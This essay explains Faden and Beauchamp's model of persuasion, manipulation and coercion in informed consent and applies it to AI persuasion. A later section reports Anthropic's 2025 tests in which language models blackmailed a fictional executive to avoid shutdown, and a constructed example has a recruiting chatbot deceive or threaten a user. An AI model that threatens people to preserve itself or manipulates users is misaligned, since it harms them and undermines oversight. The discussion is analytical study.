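# Faden and Beauchamp's model of persuasion, manipulation and coercion, and its use for AI influence

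## Informed consent and the three kinds of influence

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to a medical treatment, or a research subject's agreement to take part in a study, with an understanding of what it involves. By the 1980s American courts, federal agencies and hospitals had developed many rules for obtaining it, and most accounts of informed consent required it to be voluntary. But a doctor who recommends surgery, a husband who pleads for it and a researcher who offers money all influence somebody's decision, and the word "voluntary" doesn't make clear which of them, if any, controls the decision.

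The bioethicist Ruth Faden and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, took up that problem in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They divided the ways one person can deliberately influence another into persuasion, manipulation and coercion, and asked which of these leave the influenced person's consent autonomous, meaning their own. The division became the usual one in bioethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists the book among the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation.

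### Two meanings of informed consent

Most writers at the time analyzed informed consent by listing its elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp reject this list as a definition in the book's eighth chapter, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. A physician undergoing a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without being told anything. They thought the list reflected the concerns of malpractice law and medical convention, above all the duty to disclose. Doctors shared this emphasis. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, cite a 1982 poll in which only 26 percent of American physicians mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment when asked what the term meant.

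Faden and Beauchamp propose that people use "informed consent" for two different things. The one that matters most to them is autonomous authorization. A patient or research subject gives it by intentionally authorizing a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, has assented without authorizing anything. To authorize a treatment, a patient must understand that he or she is taking on responsibility for it and giving the doctor the right to proceed.

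Effective consent is consent that satisfies the rules of a given hospital, research program or jurisdiction. Faden and Beauchamp use an invented case to distinguish it from autonomous authorization. Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old identical twins. Martie was born with only one kidney, and after a car accident she desperately needs a transplant. Carol, who was not seriously hurt in the accident, discusses donation in detail with the transplant team and with friends, and agrees to be the donor. She has had years to think about this choice because she expected she might face it. Her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, are furious that nobody consulted them. They sue the hospital and the team for operating on their minor daughter without authorization, since the legal age for consenting to surgery in their state is twenty-one.

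Carol authorized the operation autonomously, but her consent was not effective. Consent can also be effective without being autonomous. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp discuss, a signed form counted as valid consent as long as a reasonable person would have understood the information on it, even if the actual patient did not. If the doctor had told the patient nothing, the consent was still valid if a reasonable person, once informed, would have agreed.

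Faden and Beauchamp take it as "morally axiomatic" that autonomous authorization should be the benchmark for judging the rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer people in Carol's position, and lets through fewer consents that were not substantially autonomous. A defensible rule may still depart a long way from the benchmark, because whoever writes the rules has to consider what is fair to demand of staff and how those demands would affect patients' welfare. The burden of proof falls on whoever defends the departure.

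The classification of influences is part of the account of consent as autonomous authorization. If a legislature wrote consent rules that didn't mention manipulation, a manipulated patient's signature would be effective under those rules, but it would still be an open question whether she had autonomously authorized anything.

### The three conditions of autonomous action

Faden and Beauchamp define autonomy for actions and treat the autonomy of persons separately. Their reason, as Alichniewicz and Michalowska (2013) note in *"The angel of the house" in the realm of ART*, is that someone with the capacity to act autonomously may not use it on a particular occasion. A capable adult who signs a consent form without reading it, for example, has not used that capacity. For an action to be autonomous, the person must act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences.

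Beauchamp later restated these conditions with James Childress in *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In their account, an intentional action follows a plan, which means that the person has some representation of the steps involved and acts in a way that matches it. People intentionally do many things they wish they did not have to do, which is why noncontrol is a separate condition. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint acts intentionally and understands the situation, and the act fails to be autonomous only because another person controls it.

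An action is either intentional or not, but understanding and noncontrol come in degrees, so an action can be more or less autonomous depending on how fully it meets those two conditions. Beauchamp and Childress illustrate this with children, who begin life almost wholly under the control of others and gradually become able to resist influence and direct their own actions.

Two of the conditions are matters of degree, and both books require them to be met to a "substantial" degree. People rarely if ever have complete understanding or total freedom from influence, and a standard that almost no decision could meet would make the rules of consent pointless. In a passage that Bloche (1996), in *Beyond Autonomy*, quotes from an earlier edition of the textbook, Beauchamp and Childress argue that a patient need not be better informed or more independent than people are when they make an investment,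 hire an employee or choose a college. Osamor and Grady (2018), in *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, give the example of a woman considering a mastectomy, who must understand that the surgeon will remove her breasts but need not know which surgical technique the surgeon will use. Beauchamp and Childress admit that the line between substantial and insubstantial may look arbitrary, and they would set it case by case, in light of what the decision is for.

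The 1986 definition covers only control *by others*. The textbook also counts internal states, such as mental illness, that prevent self-direction, but Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, objects that it never discusses them at length. Walker imagines a patient, William, who goes home after knee surgery with strict instructions to exercise. He believes the exercises will work and are worth the discomfort, and he fully intends to do them, but he never gets around to it. Nobody is pressuring him and he has no disorder, yet Walker thinks he has plainly failed to govern himself. A stricter theory would count some such cases as failures of autonomy by requiring people to endorse, on reflection, the desires they act on. Beauchamp and Childress reject this theory because it would disqualify too many choices. Most shoppers, for example, have never reflected on their desire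 for snack foods, but they still choose their snacks autonomously.

Walker's cases are a fair objection to the theory as a complete account of self-rule. They are a weaker objection to it as an account of what other people may do to influence a patient's decision, which is the question the three kinds of influence are meant to address.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

In Faden and Beauchamp's model, persuasion means intentionally using reasons to get another person to freely accept a belief or a course of action. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, notes that Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with influence through emotion. Coercion requires that someone intend to influence another person by presenting a severe threat, and that the threat be credible and irresistible. Manipulation, which they called a "catch-all category", covers all other influence that is intentional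 and successful. A manipulator either changes the options a person actually has, without coercing them, or changes how the person perceives those options, without persuading them.

Osamor and Grady illustrate the three kinds of influence with a woman's decision about breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. Her partner persuades her if he reminds her how much her appearance means to her and she comes to agree that she would feel more at ease after the operation. He manipulates her if he hints that she may be less attractive to him without it, or limits what he is willing to help pay for. In their example of coercion, he threatens to leave unless she has it, but under the 1986 definition this is coercion only if she could not have resisted the threat. If she could have resisted it and it still worked, it was manipulation, because it changed her options. The classification therefore depends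 largely on resistibility, which is hard to judge.

Faden and Beauchamp also placed the three kinds of influence on a continuum from wholly controlling to wholly noncontrolling. Fleisje draws it with coercion at the controlling end, persuasion at the other and manipulation in the middle. Control is a matter of degree, but the kinds are categories that differ in how the influence works. The drawing is useful but can mislead by making them look like three amounts of the same thing. Coercion is controlling by definition, since an influence that the person could have resisted isn't coercion. Persuasion is never controlling, because a person who freely accepts a reason isn't under anyone's control. Manipulation can fall anywhere between these extremes, so knowing that someone manipulated a patient isn't enough to know whether her consent was autonomous. The woman in Osamor and Grady's example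 may still decide autonomously if she understands her options and knows that she can choose something other than what her partner wants.

Fleisje thinks the category of manipulation is too wide. It includes deliberate lies as well as tone of voice and the framing of information, and she points out that tone and framing may be neither deliberate nor avoidable. The definition partly answers this objection because it excludes influence that nobody intended. But a doctor who chooses a soothing tone for its effect is still in the same category as a doctor who lies, and the model can distinguish them only by how much each one controls the patient.

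Fleisje's recordings of hospital consultations in Norway also raise some difficulty for the idea of persuasion. One patient, facing an operation for a kidney stone, wants general anesthesia because he dreads the needle for a spinal block and doesn't want to be awake. The doctor argues for the spinal block, answers his worries one by one, and remarks that general anesthesia is "actually scary in itself". He consents hesitantly, apparently without having changed his mind. Fleisje calls this persuading, and reserves "convincing" for cases where the patient comes to want the treatment. Faden and Beauchamp's "persuasion" is closer to what she calls convincing. On their account, the doctor used the means of persuasion, but if the patient merely gave in to the doctor, he may have assented without authorizing the treatment.

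### Why someone must intend the influence

In persuasion, manipulation and coercion, one person deliberately influences another. Illness and poverty are circumstances rather than deliberate acts, and Faden and Beauchamp hold that such circumstances, however desperate, cannot coerce anyone or otherwise take away their autonomy.

Bloche explains why medical ethics needs something like the intention requirement, under which only threats that people make count as coercion. Suppose a doctor accurately tells a patient with a life-threatening cancer that only a disfiguring operation can improve her chances. The cancer is a severe and credible threat, and most people would find it irresistible. If a threat that nobody made could coerce, neither she nor many other seriously ill people could consent autonomously to treatment, and there would be little point in asking for their consent. Under the intention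 requirement, the patient's decision is still her own as long as her doctors and family don't control it.

In 1950, the political scientist Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan defined coercion by the pressure a person is under, so that "a high degree of constraint and/or inducement" is enough, whatever its source. By that definition, the cancer patient's situation is coercive. F. J. Ingelfinger similarly thought that medical research subjects' incapacity and fears for their health lend some element of coercion to every consent they give.

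Faden and Beauchamp grant that a person in dire straits may be "not free", but they think it is a confusion to infer that the person has lost autonomy. They limit control to intentional acts that other people are responsible for and could stop. Bloche objects that they never explain how freedom differs from autonomy. He reads their requirement of intentional control as strategic, because it suits writers who want to change how doctors behave and who take sickness and social conditions as given. It would suit a reformer of those conditions much less well. He also points out that people already shift between standards. Many hold that the pressures of prison prevent inmates from freely consenting to medical research, but also believe that a desperately ill inmate can consent to treatment.

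Bloche is right that the definition serves a purpose, but the purpose is reasonable. We need the intention requirement to judge whether the doctor took over the cancer patient's decision, and something like Lasswell's definition to judge how much choice she had. She had very little choice, although nobody took the decision from her. Faden and Beauchamp do leave the requirement ambiguous. They seem to mean by intention a person's purpose but, as Bloche notes, they never rule out a broader reading on which knowing that the effect was practically certain would be enough. The difference matters for careless or indifferent influence, and for AI systems whose intentions, if they have any, are unclear.

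### Classifying an influence and judging it

In a 1992 letter to Bloche, Faden wrote that no moral conclusion necessarily follows from finding that a public policy is coercive or manipulative. Some coercive policies are justified in light of people's commitments and values, and others are not.

The letter was relevant to an ongoing dispute over HIV counseling. In the 1980s, medical journals and public health authorities said that doctors should counsel women with HIV against having children, and some critics objected that such counseling was coercive in itself. On Faden's view, the critics had to show both that the counseling was coercion and that coercion was wrong in this setting. The first would have been hard to show if a doctor gave advice, made no threat and told the patient that the decision was hers.

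Many philosophers deny that the two steps can be separated so cleanly. Virginia Held maintained that there is a presumption against coercion, which strong enough reasons can overturn. Alan Wertheimer made the moral question part of the concept itself. To decide whether A coerced B, he argued, one must ask whether A proposed to make B worse off than some moral baseline, and whether B was morally entitled to give in. Bloche tends to agree with them, arguing that nobody can use a word like "coercion" without its connotations. Even writers who work with the three kinds of influence don't always follow Faden's rule. Osamor and Grady, for example, state flatly that coercion is wrong because it usurps autonomy.

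Faden's separation is still useful because judging an influence is different from judging the consent it produces. Respect for autonomy is only one of the moral principles Faden and colleagues set out at the start of the book, alongside beneficence and justice, so showing that someone controlled a decision does not by itself settle whether they were wrong to do so. Conversely, a partner who exaggerates the pain of an operation may have treated the woman badly even if her choice was autonomous.

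## Deciding when threats, offers and nudges control a choice

In Faden and Beauchamp's model, whether a manipulated patient made her own decision depends mainly on how easily she could have resisted. For offers, it also matters whether she wanted to receive them. Much of the criticism of the model is about whether anyone can apply these tests without relying on moral views that the model leaves out.

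### Threats and offers

A threat too weak to coerce someone can still control her choice. According to Bloche's explanation of the 1986 chapter, a person who gives in to such a threat acts autonomously only if she could have "reasonably easily resisted" it.

Faden and Beauchamp hold that offers never coerce, although a veiled threat may look like an offer. An offer is welcome if the person wants to receive it, even if she then turns it down. They call a choice made in response to a welcome offer "entirely autonomous", however hard the offer was to refuse. An offer she would rather not have received is unwelcome and has to pass the same test as a threat too weak to coerce.

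In one example, an impoverished mother of five is offered 25 dollars a day to take part in six day-long sessions of medical research involving painful and invasive procedures. She finds the prospect horrifying and desperately wishes she had never received the offer, but she accepts. Since the offer is unwelcome, her consent is autonomous only if she could fairly easily have refused. With five children to support and 150 dollars at stake, she probably couldn't. In the model, the offer can control her choice, but her poverty doesn't count as control. Faden and Beauchamp treat whether the researchers are exploiting her as a separate moral question.

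Under the rule about welcome offers, her consent would become autonomous if the researchers paid a thousand dollars a day and she was delighted to be asked. The procedures would hurt just as much, and the money would be harder to turn down. Anyone who worries that large payments cloud people's judgment will think this result is backwards. The rule is at least consistent, since a person who accepts an offer she was glad to get is doing what she wants to do.

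Bloche doubts that an offer can be unwelcome to someone who accepts it. The mother weighed the pain against the money and chose the money, so in his view an observer who calls the offer unwelcome is siding with doubts she overruled. But she can prefer accepting the offer to refusing it and still wish she had never received it. If she refuses, she will know that she turned down money her children needed, which gives her a reason to reproach herself that she didn't have before the offer. Bloche allows for something like this in a footnote about the emotional cost of having to decide, although he thinks that moral concerns affect how we weigh such costs. That may be true, but the moral concerns could be the mother's own rather than the observer's.

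### Whether the tests hide moral judgments

Bloche argues more broadly that resistibility, welcomeness and the line between threats and offers all depend on unstated beliefs about fairness and justice. Faden and colleagues describe their own test as "a subjective criterion of resistibility", which depends on how the particular person responds, but they don't explain how to measure this. For policy purposes, they would rely on evidence about how most people would respond. They admit that relying on resistibility leaves their theory somewhat incomplete.

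Bloche objects that nobody can observe whether a person could have resisted an influence. If a patient gave in, the claim that she could have held out is about something that never happened. He thinks we settle such claims by deciding whom to hold responsible. We direct attention to the person who made a threat, and what he should have done differently, when we call the threat irresistible, and to the person who gave in when we call it easy to resist.

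This argument proves less than Bloche wants. The claim that a glass would have broken if dropped is also about something that never happened, yet it involves no moral judgment. We can estimate how hard it was for a patient to refuse from her past behavior and that of similar patients. But Bloche is right that setting the cutoff requires a moral judgment. Even if seven in ten women in the mother's position would accept the offer, we still need a view about how much pressure a person ought to withstand to decide whether the offer was reasonably easy to resist.

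The bioethicist Joseph Millum states such a view openly. He imagines a robber who says "Your money or I mock you!" Because we would expect the victim to resist, the threat doesn't invalidate his consent. Under a subjective criterion, it could invalidate the consent of a victim who is terrified of ridicule.

Bloche's argument is strongest for the line between threats and offers. He imagines a woman of thirty-eight who hopes for a child and has no health insurance. She learns that she has HIV and an infection that needs treatment. The only free clinic within a day's drive will treat her if she agrees not to become pregnant and consents to Norplant, a contraceptive implant. If she has a right to medical care, the clinic is threatening to withhold something she is entitled to. If she has no such right, it is offering her something extra. Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer therefore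 depends on the baseline, as in Wertheimer's account of coercion. A factual baseline, such as what clinics normally do, doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide that it is the relevant one.

The damage to the model is limited, however. The woman wishes she had never received the proposal, so if it was an offer, it was an unwelcome one, and her consent is autonomous only if she could easily have refused. If it was a threat, the same test applies, and an irresistible threat clearly fails it. Classifying the proposal as a threat or an offer determines whether we call the clinic's conduct coercion, but it affects the verdict on autonomy only when the recipient might have welcomed the proposal.

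Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) later took the opposite position to Bloche's, arguing in *The concept of voluntary consent* that their account of voluntariness, unlike others in bioethics, is not value-laden. They keep two of the 1986 conditions, intention and substantial freedom from control, but say that a situation that limits someone's choices can sometimes make her decision less voluntary. Whether it does depends on the details of the case and on what she is psychologically able to cope with. That seems to loosen the 1986 rule that circumstances alone never take away autonomy.

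The view that control is a psychological fact and the view that it depends on value judgments can both be partly right. A doctor can measure blood pressure without making a value judgment, but the level that counts as too high depends on which risks matter. Similarly, how much control someone exerted over a patient may be a psychological fact, but deciding when she was "substantially" free of it requires a value judgment.

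### Measuring control

Nelson and colleagues recommend a questionnaire, the Decision Making Control Instrument, for studying voluntariness. It measures how free people felt from control by others and how much they felt they controlled the decision themselves. Nelson and colleagues hope the results will help institutions set policies for obtaining voluntary consent to research.

Asking people what controls their decisions is unreliable because they are poor judges of it, as much work in behavioral economics and cognitive science has found. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, makes a related objection to the resistibility criterion itself. When a doctor conceals an option or uses a subconscious cue, the worry is that the patient doesn't know about the influence, not that it is too strong for her. She might truthfully report feeling entirely in control. The questionnaire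 is better suited to pressure that people notice, such as a relative's insistence.

The protocol for *Coerced consent in clinical research* describes an experiment that addresses this problem. The researchers plan to ask surgical patients at Women's College Hospital to join a fictitious anesthesia trial. They will randomly assign patients to be asked either before the day of surgery or on the day itself, then compare how voluntary the consent is. They will deceive the patients because undue influence "may not be consciously perceived". Misleading people in a study of voluntary consent is a little awkward, but random assignment can reveal an effect of timing that no individual patient would notice.

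### Three types of manipulation

Faden and Beauchamp divide manipulation by what the manipulator changes. Manipulation of options covers offers, incentives, resistible threats, and adding or removing choices. Manipulation of information includes lying, withholding important facts, exaggerating, and exploiting how the framing of a fact affects people. It threatens autonomy mainly by keeping the person from substantially understanding what she is choosing. Psychological manipulation works on mental processes other than understanding, for instance through flattery, guilt or fear. It defeats autonomy if the person can't easily resist it.

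Bloche's work on HIV counseling contains a borderline case. A doctor who calmly explains the risks and advises a woman against having a child, while telling her the decision is hers, is persuading her. A doctor who says "do not have this child" is relying largely on a doctor's authority, and Bloche thinks this is a strong candidate for psychological manipulation even if the doctor also explains the risks.

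Like Fleisje, Blumenthal-Barby finds the category too wide, because it includes people whom few of us would call manipulators, such as a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a bad day. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle gives the example of a candidate who dresses up for a job interview to make an impression. One smart outfit is hardly evidence of what he is like from day to day, so the influence is non-rational, but it seems odd to call him a manipulator. Noggle uses the example to criticize definitions of manipulation as non-rational influence in general, but it applies equally well to the 1986 category.

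Faden and Beauchamp can reply that they use "manipulation" neutrally. The candidate manipulates the interviewer but doesn't control them, because the interviewer can easily discount the suit. Noggle thinks a neutral definition only postpones the difficulty, because we then need another way to tell objectionable manipulation from harmless manipulation. The resistibility test helps by identifying the cases that threaten autonomy. It doesn't identify manipulation that is wrong for other reasons, and Faden and Beauchamp never meant it to.

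Blumenthal-Barby would drop the label "manipulation" and speak of "nonargumentative influence", which either bypasses a person's reasoning or works against it. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that Noggle discusses, instead keeps a broad sense of "manipulation", in which it eases social life and is not typically bad. The breadth of the 1986 category is therefore not in itself a mistake.

### The surgeon's choice of words

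The dispute became more pressing as nudges spread. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts people's choices, without forbidding any option or greatly changing the incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea. In a standard medical example, a patient is more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90 percent of people survive it than if the surgeon says that 10 percent die, although the two statements are equivalent.

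If the surgeon chooses the survival figure to get the patient's consent, Faden and Beauchamp would count it as manipulation of information. Whether it undermines her consent depends partly on what she understood. She may realize that one patient in ten dies, or she may think the operation is nearly safe, and the surgeon can find out by asking her. Resistibility is harder to apply. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, distinguishes two senses of it. An influence may be easy to resist because resisting it takes little willpower, or because resisting it takes no special psychological skill. The survival figure is easy to resist in the first sense because it exerts no pressure, but it may be hard to resist in the second, since a patient who has never heard of framing effects has little reason to guard against one. The skill-based sense therefore partly answers Blumenthal-Barby's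 objection about unnoticed influence.

Defenders of nudges often argue that the surgeon has to frame the risk one way or the other, so choosing the frame deliberately does no additional harm. Noggle responds with the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out the door. The surgeon could also give both figures, although one of them would still have to come first.

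Blumenthal-Barby replaces the model's tests with questions about autonomy and about the relationship. The questions are whether the influence significantly blocks or burdens any options, whether the patient knows that someone is influencing her and how, and what she thinks of the influence or would think if she knew. Her opinion of it may depend on how we describe the surgeon's motive. She might reject the process if we describe it as a way to make her more likely to consent, but accept it if we describe it as a way to avoid frightening her about an operation that suits her goals. Blumenthal-Barby acknowledges this difficulty, which is serious for a test that relies on what the patient would endorse.

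Her questions about the relationship give a clearer result. Patients reasonably expect doctors to be straightforward with them and support their decisions, not just to avoid controlling them. She would let the surgeon give the survival rate first, as long as the surgeon then gave the number of deaths. She expects less balance when her doctor nags her about exercise.

Recent theories of manipulation focus instead on whether the influence makes the person's reasoning worse. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), Noggle argues that making a fact stand out is manipulative only if the fact then seems more important to the decision than it is. By 2025 he had developed a more general theory, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this approach, a surgeon who quotes the survival rate to someone who wildly overestimates the danger may not be manipulating her,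 whereas under the 1986 classification the surgeon manipulates her harmlessly. The encyclopedia entry, which Noggle revised in March 2026, reports still no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

### Graphic cigarette warnings

A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette pack works mainly through fear and disgust, and Faden and Beauchamp classify appeals to such emotions as manipulation even when the message is true. This manipulation is probably harmless, because the smoker can see the picture, knows why it is there and can still buy the pack.

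Blumenthal-Barby reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She guesses that most people would endorse the US Food and Drug Administration's use of such pictures, or at least not reject it, though she concedes that autonomy belongs to individuals and that some smokers would object strongly. She also points out that the agency's job is to protect public health, that it can't hold a reasoned discussion with every smoker, and that it is competing with the emotional appeals of cigarette advertising. Because people might still see the pictures as scare tactics, she recommends testing their reactions beforehand.

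Brown (2024), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, is more critical. Brown imagines a campaign that combines pictures of diseased lungs with appeals based on grieving relatives and the fact that most people don't smoke. It might well turn people against smoking without giving them a more accurate idea of the risks. This criticism is fair if a warning is meant to inform. But the smoker isn't authorizing anyone to do anything to her, so a warning that informs badly doesn't produce invalid consent the way a surgeon's misleading description might.

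### When manipulation invalidates consent

In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) object that Faden and Beauchamp never say which forms of manipulation are controlling enough to invalidate consent. Mandava and Millum define manipulation more narrowly, as non-coercive influence that disrespects autonomy, which excludes ordinary offers. They argue that only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent, because the deceived person doesn't know what she is agreeing to.

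Mandava and Millum hold that other manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it, but that the consent is still valid. They mention a vaccine trial in the Gambia in which some mothers said that seeing other mothers join had influenced them. If researchers exploited this in a later study by picking enthusiastic women to speak first at an information session, they would be manipulating the others, who might act on a wish to fit in that they would reject on reflection. The others would still understand the study and could reasonably say no, so their consent would be valid. The researchers' conduct would be permissible only if the study were valuable enough and they had no less objectionable way to carry it out. Mandava and Millum defend Australia's 2011 law requiring drab olive cigarette packs on the same grounds, since education alone had done little to reduce smoking and a ban was not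 feasible.

The two accounts disagree about a woman at that session who could refuse only with real difficulty. Under the 1986 model, her consent isn't autonomous, because she couldn't easily resist. Mandava and Millum consider it valid as long as refusing was a reasonable alternative. They borrow this threshold from coercion, where a threat controls someone once we would no longer hold her responsible for giving in. The threshold is clearer than Faden and Beauchamp's and, as Bloche would expect, openly rests on a moral judgment. But it would let researchers put a good deal of pressure on people and still obtain valid consent. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, rejects even milder methods, such as framing benefits and invoking social norms to raise enrollment, as an affront to voluntariness.

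Kiener argues that resistibility can give the wrong answer in both directions. In a case adapted from real clinical practice, Betty has early cervical cancer and refuses surgery that would almost certainly cure her, because she feels well and her racial prejudice stops her from trusting her Black doctor. In an ending Kiener invented, the doctor sends in a nurse, a white man from Betty's religious community whom she would believe about almost anything. He tells her only to take the evidence seriously and make up her own mind. She does, sees that she was wrong and consents. She couldn't have resisted the nurse's influence and didn't know about the plan, but her consent seems to be her own. Faden and Beauchamp could accept this by saying that the nurse controlled whether she looked at the evidence, not what she decided. But Kiener notes that steering a patient's attention can sometimes invalidate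 her consent, for example when a doctor makes some evidence vivid and leaves the rest obscure.

In Kiener's other case, a researcher ambushes a man named Alan on live television and asks him to join a clinical trial. Alan has publicly said that people have a duty to volunteer, but he dreads medical procedures. He recognizes what the researcher is doing and agrees anyway. Kiener stipulates that the influence is easy to resist, but still thinks the consent is flawed. He proposes that a nudge undermines voluntary consent when the person using it could not justify it to the patient. This explains what is wrong with the ambush better than what is wrong with Alan's consent. If Alan could easily have refused, it is hard to see why his answer wasn't voluntary. If the cameras made refusing too hard for him, Kiener's conclusion already follows from the 1986 test.

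## Classifying and measuring persuasion by AI

Faden and Beauchamp wrote about influence by people. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, applied their three kinds of influence to health apps and devices, such as a pill bottle that flashes when a dose is due. Because such a bottle doesn't give users reasons, Jacobs widened persuasion to include non-rational means such as defaults and peer pressure, provided that users know about the influence and how it works, that it doesn't significantly block their options, and that it serves their own goals. Jacobs redefined manipulation as hidden influence. Chatbots are closer than pill bottles to the human influence Faden and Beauchamp wrote about, because they can argue, flatter, lie and threaten in ordinary conversation.

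### Two versions of the model for AI

Two long papers from Google DeepMind, with several authors in common, cite the 1986 book and then change its scheme in different ways.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. They use "persuasion" for any influence that a person could in theory resist, including both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. In Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 model, persuasion and manipulation are mutually exclusive. El-Sayed and colleagues group them together partly because real conversations mix them. For example, a fitness coach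 may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about her body in the same session.

Their definition of manipulative output also leaves out intention. Output counts as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs or behavior by those means. This suits developers who want to find and reduce manipulation in a model, since they don't have to decide whether a chatbot intends anything.

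El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions largely leave out manipulation of options. A resistible threat, which the 1986 model counts as manipulation, needn't exploit a bias or misrepresent anything, and it may give someone a good reason to comply. It doesn't fit their definition of coercion either, because that definition requires irresistible incentives. They add that coercion through language includes threatening verbal tactics, which might cover a resistible threat, but only if they drop the requirement that it be irresistible.

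In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) list rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation as categories that can overlap. Faden and Beauchamp treated lying as manipulation of information, but Gabriel and colleagues discuss deception separately. They point out that language models make plausible false statements, although the models may not be capable of literally intending to deceive.

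In both papers, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of an online casino that offers free bets to gambling addicts whenever their cursor movements suggest they are about to leave. Faden and Beauchamp treated exploitation as a separate moral question rather than a kind of influence, as in the case of the impoverished mother.

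Gabriel and colleagues follow Faden and Beauchamp in not treating manipulation as wrong by definition. They judge each act of influence by factors such as the influencer's intent, how visible the influence is, who benefits, and what people expect from the relationship. El-Sayed and colleagues accept the common view that manipulation is wrong in itself, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. A morally neutral definition is hard to maintain for exploitation, because calling an advantage unfair is a moral judgment.

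### A chatbot recruits for a drug trial

A constructed example shows how the 1986 model applies. Dana has frequent migraines and uses a health chatbot. The company that runs it earns a fee for every user who joins a trial of a new drug, and has designed the chatbot to recruit them. The company therefore intends the influence, whether or not a chatbot can have intentions. In an earlier study, the drug halved the number of migraine attacks, but one patient in twenty had severe nausea. Half the people in the new trial will get a placebo.

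Suppose the chatbot tells Dana all of this, including the fee, and reminds her that her current medicine has stopped working and that she has said she would accept nausea to have fewer attacks. She thinks it over, finds the argument convincing and joins. This is persuasion, and her consent is autonomous as long as she understood what she was told.

Suppose instead that the chatbot describes the side effects only by saying that 95 percent of patients had no severe nausea. The figure is true, but the company chose the wording to reassure her, which makes it manipulation of information, like the surgeon's survival figure. Her consent may still be autonomous if she realizes that one patient in twenty did have severe nausea. If she thinks the drug has practically no side effects, she may not understand the trial well enough to authorize her part in it.

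In a third version, the chatbot falsely says that everyone in the trial will get the drug, and Dana joins because she wants relief now. This is also manipulation of information, and her consent isn't autonomous, because she doesn't know what she is agreeing to. A lie about something that doesn't matter to her, such as how many people joined last week, might not affect her understanding. If the chatbot's claim about the drug was a mistake that nobody intended, it wouldn't count as manipulation under the 1986 model, but her consent still wouldn't be autonomous, because she wouldn't understand what she had agreed to.

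Finally, the chatbot says it will stop renewing Dana's prescriptions unless she joins the trial. If a nearby pharmacy can renew them just as well, she can easily refuse, so the threat is manipulation of options and her consent can be autonomous if she joins anyway. If she believes the threat, has no other way to get medicine she can't do without, and couldn't resist it, the threat is coercion and her consent is not autonomous. In other cases, she could refuse only with great difficulty. These also count as manipulation in the model, but the threat controls her decision. Dana understands the trial equally well in all these cases, so a test of her understanding wouldn't reveal the problem.

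### Threats made by AI systems

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues described coercion by AI as "largely hypothetical" and left physical coercion out of their study. Gabriel and colleagues thought existing systems could already be used for blackmail and threats by text.

Experiments soon made the text version less hypothetical. In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported tests in which it gave language models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did so in most of theirs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates don't measure how often a model would threaten a real user.

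The tests showed threats but no coercion as Faden and Beauchamp define it. The executive didn't exist, so the tests couldn't show whether the threat was irresistible. They also raise a problem about intention. Anthropic hadn't instructed the models to blackmail anyone, so if a model can't intend to influence a person, a real executive who gave in to such a threat would not have been coerced in the 1986 sense. That would be a strange result, and it is a reason either to count some AI systems as influencers or to relax the intention requirement.

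### How far AI changes people's minds

There is far more evidence about influence by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

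The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on how the AI argued narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. This restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

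In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's political effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations.

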